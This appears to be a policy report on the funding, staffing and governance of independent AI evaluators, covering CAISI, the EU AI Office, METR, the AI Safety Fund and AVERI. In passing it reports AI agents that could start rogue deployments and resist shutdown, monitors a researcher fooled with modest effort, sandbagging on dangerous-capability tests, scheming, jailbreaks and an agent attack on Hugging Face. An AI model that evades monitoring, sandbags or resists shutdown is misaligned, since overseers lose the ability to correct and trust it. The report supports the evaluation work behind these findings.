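The average lot is worth about €1.5m, which is enough for a small specialist team and some computing but would not last long if the tests needed constant renewal. The arrangement is more promising than the amount because the Commission writes the specification, picks the contractor and pays, leaving the companies whose models are tested no say in who builds the tests. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted their consortium to assign evaluators for much the same reason.

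The EU's AI Act also allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to require the developer to give access. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. An evaluator under contract to the AI Office could in principle test a model against its owner's wishes, which no evaluator working for CAISI or AISI can do at present.

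### Is public money worth its costs?

Supporters of public funding usually argue that a government sells nothing to the companies it tests, so its institute avoids the conflicts of interest that come with dues and certification fees. The institute may still not be neutral, depending on the government's other goals.

Having no commercial client is a weaker guarantee of CAISI's impartiality than it sounds, because the government has other goals for it. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI as of March 2026, including spreading AI through the US economy, helping American AI win acceptance abroad, and tracking competition with China. The 2027 request describes the extra money as a means to American "technological and marketplace dominance". These goals give CAISI some reason to publicise the faults of Chinese models and say less about those of American ones. That doesn't make its measurements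 wrong, and its work on secure deployment gives it a reason to find faults in American models too.

Access to secrets is a better argument for public institutes. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires people who know how such weapons work, and a private consortium cannot easily employ them or store their knowledge. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group, chaired by CAISI, whose first members included the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Members lend experts and equipment and carry out joint risk assessments, so CAISI can draw on more than its own $11m. For the most dangerous subjects, access to secrets alone may justify public institutes.

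NIST's budget request would enlarge CAISI but cut funding for two programmes whose expertise is relevant to its work. The biotechnology programme would fall from $57.4m to $38m, and the cybersecurity and privacy programme from $88m to $85m. Biology and hacking are two of the main subjects on which CAISI tests models. The number of positions in both programmes would stay the same, so CAISI may still be able to consult their staff, but they would have less money for laboratories and research.

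Yearly budgets make this work hard to plan. For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed cutting NIST's research programme from $857m to $707m, but Congress approved $844m, according to March 2026 figures from Gates and Szakal. That was good for the agency, but its managers had to spend months preparing for two very different budgets. Their June presentation still listed the 2026 spending plan as under review by the executive branch, more than eight months into the fiscal year. Developers release several models in that time. A membership association with a settled budget of $3m may be able to commission a test sooner than an agency with far more money.

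Politics can also change what the money is for. The Commerce Secretary renamed the US institute and gave it new aims without a new law, and NIST shifted the consortium's purpose in the same direction a year later. By October 2026 NIST was inviting applicants to help build a measurement science for "super intelligence". A company board can also change its aims, but only for its own company, whereas NIST's change applied to 280 other organisations. Members who joined in 2024 to work on AI safety had to accept the new scope to stay.

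Pay is another constraint. US law capped most federal salaries at $195,200 in 2025, and frontier developers can offer an experienced researcher several times that. A larger budget for CAISI does not raise the cap. The centre can use the money to hire more people at the permitted rate, or to hire contractors, who can pay their staff more. If it uses contractors, it depends on the small group of private evaluators that also work for the developers. The EU's tender faces the same shortage of evaluators, because its bidders must either come from that group or learn the work with public funding.

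On balance, public money is most valuable for tests that need classified knowledge or the power to compel access, which private funders can't supply. It is less obviously suited to keeping an ordinary question bank up to date, which needs modest sums every year without interruption. The House bill would help a little with continuity, because a future secretary could not abolish a centre that exists by statute, but the centre would still have to ask Congress for money every year.

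## Philanthropic money

Foundations and wealthy individuals can pay for evaluations that have no customer. METR's *Featured Research* lists three 2025 assessments of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, that involved no company. An association of American developers would have had little reason to spend its dues on this work. CAISI also tests Chinese models, but it is part of the US government, which competes with China.

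Donors can also pay for research that companies have reason to avoid. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals on AI evaluation from anyone, including people who wanted to found an organisation. It wanted tests hard enough that a high score would be strong evidence of danger, with tasks that would take world-class experts days or longer. It also wanted to know how easily a developer could train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test unnoticed. Developers are unlikely to fund that research because it could help others catch them doing this.

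Donors and industry share the cost of some expensive experiments. In June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, were funding a study of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. One group would attempt a multi-step procedure with help from a leading model, and the other with only the internet. Such a study costs far more than giving a model a list of questions because it requires recruiting novices and running a laboratory. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would first review the results, and whether and when they were published would depend on that review.

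### Restricted, general and multi-year money

A restricted grant pays only for a stated purpose. In March 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $18,550 for SecureBio to build an online dashboard of models' scores on biology tests, according to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025). A general grant, also called an unrestricted grant, can pay for anything within the recipient's mission. The donation platform Every.org bundles small gifts to METR and passes them on without restrictions, according to METR's *Why donate?*. A multi-year commitment is a promise of money over several years and can be restricted or general.

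A hypothetical evaluator spends $2m a year, mostly on salaries, and a developer unexpectedly offers it two weeks with an unreleased model. If the $2m is restricted to building a virology test, the evaluator has to ask the donor before moving its staff, and the two weeks may be over before the donor replies. With a one-year general grant, it can start at once but can't promise a new engineer a job beyond the end of the year. With a general commitment of $2m a year for three years, it can start at once, offer the engineer a longer job, and plan to replace its test questions as models begin to answer them reliably.

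Donors have good reasons to restrict their grants. A donor who funds a virology test wants the money spent on that test, not on office rent. But the evaluator still has to pay rent, and if it lives on restricted grants, it has no money to keep its team together between projects. Open Philanthropy expected its evaluation grants to range from $0.2m to $5m and to last between six months and two years. An evaluator with a six-month grant has to look for its next one almost as soon as it starts work.

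Commitments are less reliable than cash. An evaluator cannot pay this year's salaries with money due in two years, and a donor's plans or finances may change before then.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic supporters: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Eric Schmidt, whose organisation Schmidt Sciences appears in his place in later accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the total at over $10m, and the Forum's annual report later put it at $12m. Neither document separates the companies' contributions from the philanthropists'.

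The money was mainly for new evaluations and for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. It also helped the companies keep a promise they had made to the White House earlier that year to help outsiders find vulnerabilities in their systems. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy founded in 1997, would run the Fund with advice from a committee of independent experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience.

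The AI Safety Fund's first round gave $4m to 12 recipients, about $330,000 each on average. The Fund invited them instead of holding an open competition. It would pay only for research on deployed models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This kept the grants simple because nobody had to negotiate access to an unreleased model. But it also prevented the Fund's researchers from examining models before release, when a bad result is most useful.

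An open call on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content followed. It closed in January 2025 after drawing over 100 proposals. The administrator ran out of money before the winners were announced.

In its closure notice, the Meridian Institute (2025) blamed its financial crisis on a shrinking pipeline of work and a difficult funding environment for American nonprofits. Its board chair added that recent policy changes had hurt an organisation whose finances were already weak. Meridian planned to lay off most of its staff and close by the end of September. The Forum dates the announcement to June 2025, but Meridian's own notice is dated 12 May, which is more likely to be right.

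The Fund still had money. The Forum took over its management and awarded more than $5.2m to 11 recipients in November 2025, ten months after the call had closed. Meridian's closure can't have caused the whole delay, because Meridian announced it nearly four months into the delay, and reviewing 100 proposals takes time.

Ten months is a long wait in AI evaluation because models improve quickly. Open Philanthropy gave the example of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics on which leading models scored under 2% when it came out. By the time Open Philanthropy published its call for proposals a few months later, OpenAI's o3 model had scored 25%. A proposal written in late 2024 to measure the limits of AI agents may well have needed changes by the time the money arrived.

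The wait also favoured applicants with other income. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, including the California Institute of Technology, the University of Toronto and established evaluators such as Apollo Research. Two of them, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, had already built tests with the Fund's money. Apollo's new project is a monitor to catch AI agents that scheme, and Morgan State University will compare how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

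The two rounds add up to about $9.2m, which would leave at most $2.8m for administration and later grants. The remainder may be smaller, because the executive director says in a letter in the annual report that more than $10m has been allocated. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to research.

The Frontier Model Forum has managed the AI Safety Fund directly since the Fund's previous administrator, Meridian, announced its closure, according to the newer version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, which includes news up to December 2025. An older version, which mentions no call after the one that closed in January 2025, is out of date in describing the Fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime". Meridian Prime was probably an arm of the Meridian Institute. The announcement of the first grants uses both names for the administrator,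 and the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) also names Meridian Prime as the administrator.

The fund had an outside administrator when the philanthropists contributed to it, but the developers' own association later took over running it. The Forum may well choose good projects. It describes its review of the proposals as rigorous but does not name the reviewers in the announcement.

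### A test that the Fund paid for

The Fund supported SecureBio's work on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some of the test's questions involve working out why an experiment went wrong, but none contain explicitly hazardous material. A high score is evidence that a model has knowledge that could help a dangerous project, but not that someone using the model could complete one.

The questions are hard even for specialists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that human experts scored 21.1% on the questions that need no images. Beam's developer tested the model on only these 107 questions and left out the other 172, so Beam's result does not apply to the whole test. The report's total of 279 questions is lower than the 322 that the Forum gives. SecureBio may have dropped some questions since the launch, so it would help to check which set each score is based on before comparing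 an early one with a recent one.

Developers' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all use the test, so a developer can use it without having paid for it. In a membership association this would be free-riding, and other members might stop paying. Philanthropic donors don't have that reason to stop, because they wanted the test to be widely used.

A finished test can take a long time to reach users. Nemesys Insights used its earlier grant to write roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but the Forum's annual report still listed the dataset as forthcoming, pending a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous.

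### METR's money

METR took in $13.6m in contributions in 2024, or 99.7% of its revenue, and spent $8.2m, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It finished the year with $5.4m in net assets, enough for about eight months at that rate of spending.

In October 2024 METR announced support from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's share was about $17m. Its 2024 accounts show total contributions below that amount, so METR presumably recorded some of the money later.

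In an August 2026 entry in its *Updates*, METR reported commitments of around $71m over the previous six months, a much larger jump than the one before. That is more than eight times what METR spent in 2024 and nearly twice CAISI's 2026 budget and the administration's 2027 request combined, although METR's commitments may cover more years. METR plans to spend the money on work including risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems and research into AI systems that help to improve AI. This much funding also makes it easier to take on unplanned work, such as METR's investigation that summer of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face.

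METR does not accept money from AI companies or payment for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Some of its income comes from governments, including support from AISI and payment from the European AI Office for technical assistance.

METR accepts what it calls "significant" amounts of free tokens from developers, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR would have to buy tokens or run fewer tests on that company's models. The rules therefore keep METR from depending on developers' cash, but it still depends on their cooperation. Its donors could now pay for many tokens, but they can't buy access to unreleased models.

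### One report on four developers

METR's early work with developers was informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes pilot tests for which companies gave computing credits and some non-public access but made no formal arrangements to continue. The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was much more organised. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and none paid dues or a fee.

Under negotiated agreements with four companies, METR tested each company's models and reviewed non-public information about their capabilities and controls, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report of over 300 pages on all four. The companies could approve which non-public evidence was published, according to METR's posts as reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

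METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

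The evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and incidents that companies had reported privately to METR. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, posing as a misbehaving AI to test the company's monitoring software. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had had access to the researcher's notes. METR thinks today's models would find it very hard to evade the monitors in the same way because they do their difficult reasoning in text that a monitor can read.

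This was shared evaluation without a membership association. METR could apply one method to four rival companies over the same period, although each company dealt only with METR. METR calls the report a pilot and argues that such assessments could run periodically, but any of the four could decline to take part again. Amazon and Microsoft, which sit on the Forum's board with these four, did not take part in the pilot.

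In an update to its donors, METR called the report the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind, so the claim should not be taken as an outside judgment. Still, the access was unusually deep, and an evaluator who could test only a public product could not have reached these conclusions.

### A new institute for auditing

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) relies on donors. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded it to develop standards for auditing AI companies and to promote policies that would make such audits the norm. It does not intend to carry out audits itself, so it has no obvious service to sell.

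*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5m by its launch in January 2026, toward a goal of $13m to support 14 staff for two years. That goal comes to about $460,000 per person per year, including non-staff costs. At the full planned spending rate, the launch money would have lasted about 14 months.

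One of AVERI's donors has a commercial interest in its success. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer, writes standards for AI systems, and Brundage told Kahn that the company sees auditing as a way to check compliance with them. If AVERI persuades businesses to expect audits, those standards may become more valuable.

AVERI also accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, as long as they are not executives. Brundage described these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and would like more accountability. This defence is reasonable, because someone who gives money to get their own employer audited is unlikely to be trying to buy leniency. But many of these employees own shares in the company, and the cost of future audits could affect the value of those shares. The conflict would be more serious at METR, which publishes judgements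 about particular developers, so METR's stricter rule makes sense. The rule probably costs METR a lot of money, since AI companies employ many rich people who are worried about AI.

### Does philanthropy buy independence?

The argument for philanthropic funding is that evaluators can publish bad news about developers that don't fund them. The Frontier Risk Report gives this some support, because in it METR publicly reported that agents at four cooperating companies might plausibly go rogue. But METR, like the government institutes, still depended on the companies for access.

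Independence from the donors themselves is harder to establish. METR's website names 17 supporters or groups of supporters, but they may not be equally important. Impala's grant data page, *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, lists the largest single grant as $4.5m. If that arrived in 2024, it was a third of the year's contributions. The Audacious Project's support was enough to cover about two years of METR's work at its rate of spending at the time. Outsiders may not see every gift. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects that METR sorts into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally restricted.

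Some donors also support more than one organisation. Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation have supported both METR and the AI Safety Fund. Tallinn gave to the AI Safety Fund, and METR receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises on much of his giving. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given to both METR and AVERI. If a few of these donors lost interest in AI, several evaluators would have to cut back at the same time.

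Donors also affect which risks get studied. Open Philanthropy's call accepted new benchmarks only if they tested AI agents on capabilities relevant to global catastrophe. Someone who wanted to test whether chatbots give bad medical advice would have needed another funder. When many evaluators depend on donors with similar worries, they are likely to neglect the same subjects.

Some donors have ties to the companies being tested. Half of the AI Safety Fund's eight supporters are developers. Of the other four, Tallinn led Anthropic's $124m funding round in 2021, and Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested in it. Either may have sold or given away his shares since then. As worded, the rule on METR's donation page bars gifts from developers' employees but not from their investors, although an investor can gain far more than an ordinary employee from a developer's success.

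None of this proves that donors have changed a result. Publishing a finding that disappoints donors would be evidence against their influence, and METR has at least one possible example. Its randomised trial found that experienced software developers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Donors who support METR because they fear rapid progress in AI might have expected the opposite. METR published the result and features it on its donations page.

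## Who does the work

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could get the funds it needed but that a shortage of qualified researchers was holding back its growth, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. METR had 35 staff at the time. The $71m in its recent commitments would pay 158 people for a year at $450,000 each, a salary towards the upper end of METR's job advertisements, before computing and office costs.

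A shared evaluation body can employ its own staff, rely on volunteers, borrow people from its members or hire contractors. Most combine these, and the choice affects more than the wage bill.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | Who directs the person | What stays when the person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing employees | The host, even when there is no model to test | The host | Code, records and private questions, but not skills that nobody wrote down |
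| Volunteers | The volunteers or their employers, while the host pays for coordination | Group chairs, mostly by persuasion | Whatever the volunteers put into shared files |
| Secondment | The member that lends the person | The host day to day, but the member still controls pay and promotion | Shared files, while the experience goes back to the member |
| Contractors | The client, usually by project | The contractor, within the terms of the contract | Whatever the contract obliges the contractor to hand over |

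### Standing employees

Brundage and colleagues report that AISI had over 100 technical staff, roughly three times METR's total headcount. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists base pay for AISI's senior technical roles at $126,000 to $175,000. If 100 people earned the maximum, their salaries would total $17.5m a year, or about a fifth of AISI's budget. Pensions and other employment costs would add to that, though many of the 100 presumably earn less. AISI also has priority access to national supercomputers, so it doesn't have to buy all its computing at market prices.

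Employees are expensive between releases because the host pays them even when no developer has a model ready. But they can use that time to write new questions and repair old tests, which project budgets often leave out. They also learn things that are hard to put in a manual, such as how to tell whether a model failed because it couldn't do the task or because the evaluator set the task up badly.

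A team can preserve knowledge of how an evaluation works better than any one person can. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report on how far public models could speed up AI research, lists 11 contributors, nearly a third of METR's August headcount. If two of them left, nine people would still know how the measurements worked, whereas a three-person evaluator that lost two would be close to starting again.

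Permanent teams are slower to change direction, since a virologist can't switch to testing hacking skills when the priority changes. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to build and keep enough expertise, and to adapt quickly to new kinds of model. They conclude that private organisations should do most auditing, under public oversight. They have an interest in more auditing, but the pay figures below support their claim about retention.

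### Volunteers

The safety working group at MLCommons has four workstreams, each with one or more named leads: AI agents, multimodal systems (those that handle images or sound as well as text), security, and scaling and analytics. This volunteer effort draws on people who already work in evaluation. For example, Sean McGregor, one of the three leads for agents, also co-wrote AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing*.

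Attending the weekly half-hour meeting takes about 26 hours a year, which few employers would notice. Designing a benchmark takes much longer, and the volunteer's employer decides how much of that time to allow. The chairs can set deadlines but can't discipline someone who misses one because of their employer's product launch. Volunteers are therefore best suited to work that can wait a week, like reviewing hazard categories, and badly suited to urgent work, like testing a model that is about to be released.

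MLCommons reduces the damage from departures by having volunteers share their work. On its planned testing platform, a newcomer could see what earlier volunteers had built. MLCommons is more vulnerable to losing a leader. Peter Mattson, the Google engineer who co-chairs the safety group, is also president of MLCommons and co-founded it. If Google gave him a job that left no time for these roles, MLCommons would have to fill both at once.

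### Secondment

In a secondment, an employee of a member organisation works at the consortium but stays on the member's payroll. Engineers on assignment from chip companies did much of the work at SEMATECH, an American semiconductor consortium. Clear examples of secondment are harder to find in AI evaluation, probably in part because a developer would not want a rival's employee to examine its unreleased model and then go back to the rival.

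Members' staff do the NIST AI Consortium's work while staying on their employers' payrolls. They don't move to NIST or report to managers there, but NIST controls who takes part by requiring each member's agreement to name every participant.

Replacing someone therefore takes an amendment to the agreement. In July 2026, NIST told members that it would issue amendments for new staff only after finishing the current round of amendments for the whole consortium. It expected activities to resume in earnest in August. A member whose only biosecurity specialist resigned in July could have missed the start of the work even if it had already hired a replacement.

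Divided loyalty is a more serious problem with borrowed staff. Brundage and colleagues give an example from aviation, where the US regulator let Boeing employees represent it in certifying aircraft. In internal surveys, 39% of those employees perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Boeing itself had certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts before two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

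These employees stayed at Boeing and judged Boeing's aircraft, so their conflict of interest was worse than that of a Google engineer on loan to a consortium that tests everyone's models. But the engineer would still go back to Google, where a manager would decide on their next promotion. A consortium could reduce this pressure by keeping borrowed staff away from their own employer's models and those of its closest competitors, but with only six or so frontier developers, that might leave them little to test.

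### Contractors

A contract can bring in a skill that an organization needs only once, but it also makes the cost visible, which can be unwelcome. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. To do this responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1m to $2m, not including the cost of writing the test.

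The main economic argument for using contractors is that their test results can be reused. When Scale AI announced its arrangement with the US institute in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, it said that a developer could test a model once and share the results with institutes in several countries. Established product-testing companies do something similar by using the same laboratories and field engineers for many kinds of product. Brundage and colleagues think this explains why a few large firms dominate that industry.

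In return, the client loses some control over knowledge, because a contractor that spends four months learning to test AI agents takes the skill to its next customer, who may be the client's rival. A consortium may not mind, since it wants methods to spread, but it should at least get the code, the records and enough instruction to run the test again.

Agreements can also restrict what evaluators share. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its models and safeguards. Apollo will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that compiles the announcements. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently.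 Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. As a result, the evaluators' staff will learn things they cannot share with the next institute that asks for help.

When several contractors work on one evaluation, it can be unclear who is responsible for the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest a lead auditor who is responsible for all the work, including what subcontractors do. This is sensible, but the lead then needs enough expertise to notice poor work in subjects it hired others to cover.

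### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a simpler arrangement in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models so that these wouldn't interfere with the tests. They looked for problems including self-preservation, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests.

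Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially how readily they helped with misuse. Models from both companies showed some sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions from different sources conflicted. They usually recognised when they were uncertain and avoided making inaccurate statements. They did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They did especially well on some tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against what its developers want, and especially badly on others.

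Anthropic and OpenAI both had reasons to go easy on each other. Each was testing the other, so a harsh report might have brought one in return. OpenAI also presented the exercise as a demonstration that laboratories can work together, and Anthropic said it wanted to help this kind of evaluation mature. Competitors might also exaggerate each other's faults, but that suspicion is easier to dismiss here because Anthropic's main finding went against its commercial interest.

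The exchange needed no dues, host or new employees. Each company directed and presumably paid its own staff, and kept the experience they gained. But the results were out of date by the time they appeared, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1, and each company said its newer model was an improvement. To keep the results current, the companies would have had to repeat the work for every major release.

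PYMNTS mentions no plan for a second round, so the exchange appears to have been a single project that lacked the permanence a consortium needs. Both companies promised in September 2026 to bring in independent evaluators, which suggests that they saw a need for something more regular, though they could still hold another exchange. Exchanges also become harder to manage as more companies join. Two companies need two sets of tests on each other, while six would need 30 if each tested all the others. A shared team could test each company once, which would take six sets.

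### How scarce are evaluators?

The pay figures show why public bodies lose people. All of these come from *Regulating AI Agents*, which converts them to US dollars:

| Employer | Base pay for technical roles |
|---|---|
| European AI Office, senior roles | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| AISI, senior roles | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies in Europe, senior roles | $241,000 to $422,000, with some above $724,000 |

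The company figures exclude shares, which can be worth more than the salary. METR's figures are low even before shares are counted. METR advertises $250,000 to $450,000 for its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* role, with the possibility of much more for exceptional candidates, and 金融界 gives a maximum of $503,000 across METR's vacancies. On its careers page, METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs".

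Donations can partly close the pay gap between nonprofit evaluators and developers, but they widen the gap between nonprofits and governments. An AISI researcher on $175,000 could more than double their salary at METR without joining a developer, although living costs in Berkeley, where METR has its office, would take some of the increase. AISI has also given METR money, and a government that funds a nonprofit evaluator may be helping it hire the government's own staff.

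METR still has trouble hiring despite high pay. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* put its staff at about 30 earlier in 2026, so METR had added only about five people by August. Barnes said that ideally she would make the team many times larger. This is strong evidence that people with the particular skills METR wants are scarce, but not that evaluators in general are.

Vals AI, a company that tests models for developers, had much less trouble hiring. After Vals raised $40m from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Inc. Russia reported that the company had grown from eight employees to 25 in under a year and planned to hire another 10 to 15. Vals mostly tests whether models can do practical work in areas such as law, finance and software, so it may be able to recruit from those professions. METR looks for researchers who can study whether an AI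 agent would evade its developer's controls. Vals can presumably also offer employees shares, which a nonprofit can't.

The shortage also means that evaluators and developers hire from the same small group. METR's *Beth Barnes* says that Barnes worked with DeepMind's chief scientist and then at OpenAI, where she tested code models for misaligned behaviour before release, which is almost exactly the experience an outside evaluator needs. Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, appeared on a Lawfare podcast as an evaluations lead at Scale AI, the company the institute had chosen to run tests. Her move shows one place the institute's former staff could take their experience, but not how many people the institute lost during its 2025 reorganisation.

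*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) treats this overlap as a threat to the quality of evaluation. It cites research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees, who often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Rules that exclude a developer's shareholders don't address this, because people who sell their shares can still hold the same opinions.

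Former insiders know where a company is likely to hide or overlook a problem, so excluding them would make evaluators more independent but less capable. Adding people from elsewhere is more practical. Kalkar and colleagues want teams to include specialists in the settings where people use AI. They also propose certificates and blind proficiency tests modelled on forensic science, in which examiners don't know which cases are real. Brundage and colleagues would train graduate students and other academics, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. Academics could probably start on well-defined tests within months, but neither proposal would quickly produce someone able to lead a difficult investigation.

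Personal ties also help evaluators get information, and the people who supply it can lose their jobs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its sensitive information rules. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account and said it was committed to working with outside assessors. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who relied on those employees to explain OpenAI's systems would have needed another contact.

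### How many people would a shared team need?

A rough calculation shows how large a common testing team would have to be. It rests on these assumptions, all invented for the example:

- Six developers take part, and each releases a model every two months.
- One evaluation takes 24 person-weeks, for example six people working for four weeks.
- Each person has 40 working weeks a year for evaluations, after holidays, illness and training.
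- The team spends no time writing new tests.

If six developers each make six releases a year, evaluating every release takes 36 evaluations. At 24 person-weeks each, that is 864 person-weeks of work. If each person works 40 weeks a year, the work takes 21.6 people, so the team needs 22.

If each evaluation takes twice as long, the team needs 44 people. It would need far more if each were as deep as Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, which took six people four months, or about 104 person-weeks.

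| Person-weeks per evaluation | Person-weeks per year | People needed | Salaries at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 864 | 22 | $7.7m |
| 48 | 1,728 | 44 | $15.4m |
| 104 | 3,744 | 94 | $32.9m |

The salary is the midpoint of METR's advertised range for researchers. At that salary, even the smallest team would cost more than twice the Frontier Model Forum's annual revenue of $3m. At AISI's pay, the team would cost about $3.3m, still more than the Forum's revenue, even before paying for computing.

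The assumption about writing tests is the least realistic. If evaluators spent half their time replacing old questions and building new tests, every team in the table would need twice as many people. But a team would probably get faster with practice, and it could automate routine checks. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, but METR reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so it would be risky for a team to plan on getting much faster.

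Sharing reduces staffing by only two people in this example. A developer that tested only its own six models would need 3.6 people, or four in practice, so six separate teams would employ 24 people, compared with the consortium's 22. The larger gain is in speed. Four people would need six weeks to finish one evaluation, while 22 could finish it in a little over a week if they could divide the work perfectly and no other model needed testing.

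Evaluators have to work quickly because developers choose the release dates. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. If a developer allowed one week, an evaluation that takes 24 person-weeks would need 24 people, two more than the team of 22. If two developers released models that same week, the team would need 48. Extra people may have nothing to do, though, because these testers often share a single connection to the model with others and soon reach its usage limits.

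A consortium could ask its members to spread out their releases or guarantee four weeks of access. This would slow developers in a competitive market, but it could help the consortium more than hiring would. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that outside testing should happen during training because a capable model could cause harm before its release. That would ease the rush before release, but adding one 24 person-week evaluation during each model's training would bring the team to 44 people.

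## Who controls a test that several institutes share

An institute can control the design of a shared test without controlling the resources needed to run it, or the reverse. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of African evaluation projects and international joint testing, calls these two kinds of control design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, model access and funding that the test needs.

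Design authority also has two levels. The first is setting the framework, which means choosing the harms, measures and scoring rules. The second is contributing content within that framework, such as tasks or translations. For example, one institute may write a question in Kiswahili while another sets the rules for whether an answer passes.

The study gives each combination a name:

| | Controls the infrastructure | Does not control it |
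|---|---|---|
| **Designs the test** | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| **Does not design it, or only in part** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

Independence is "constrained" in the first case because money or staff still limit what the evaluator can do.

### A network without a common budget

The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco, with the United States as chair. Its members wanted to "minimize duplication of resources", according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). They left governance details for discussion at the meeting.

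The launch included an announcement of more than $11m for research on synthetic content, such as fake images. That figure combined separate promises from governments and donors and was not a shared budget. For instance, the US aid agency designated $3.8m and the AI Safety Fund promised $1m. The promises add up to about $11m only if the total includes just one year of South Korea's four-year programme.

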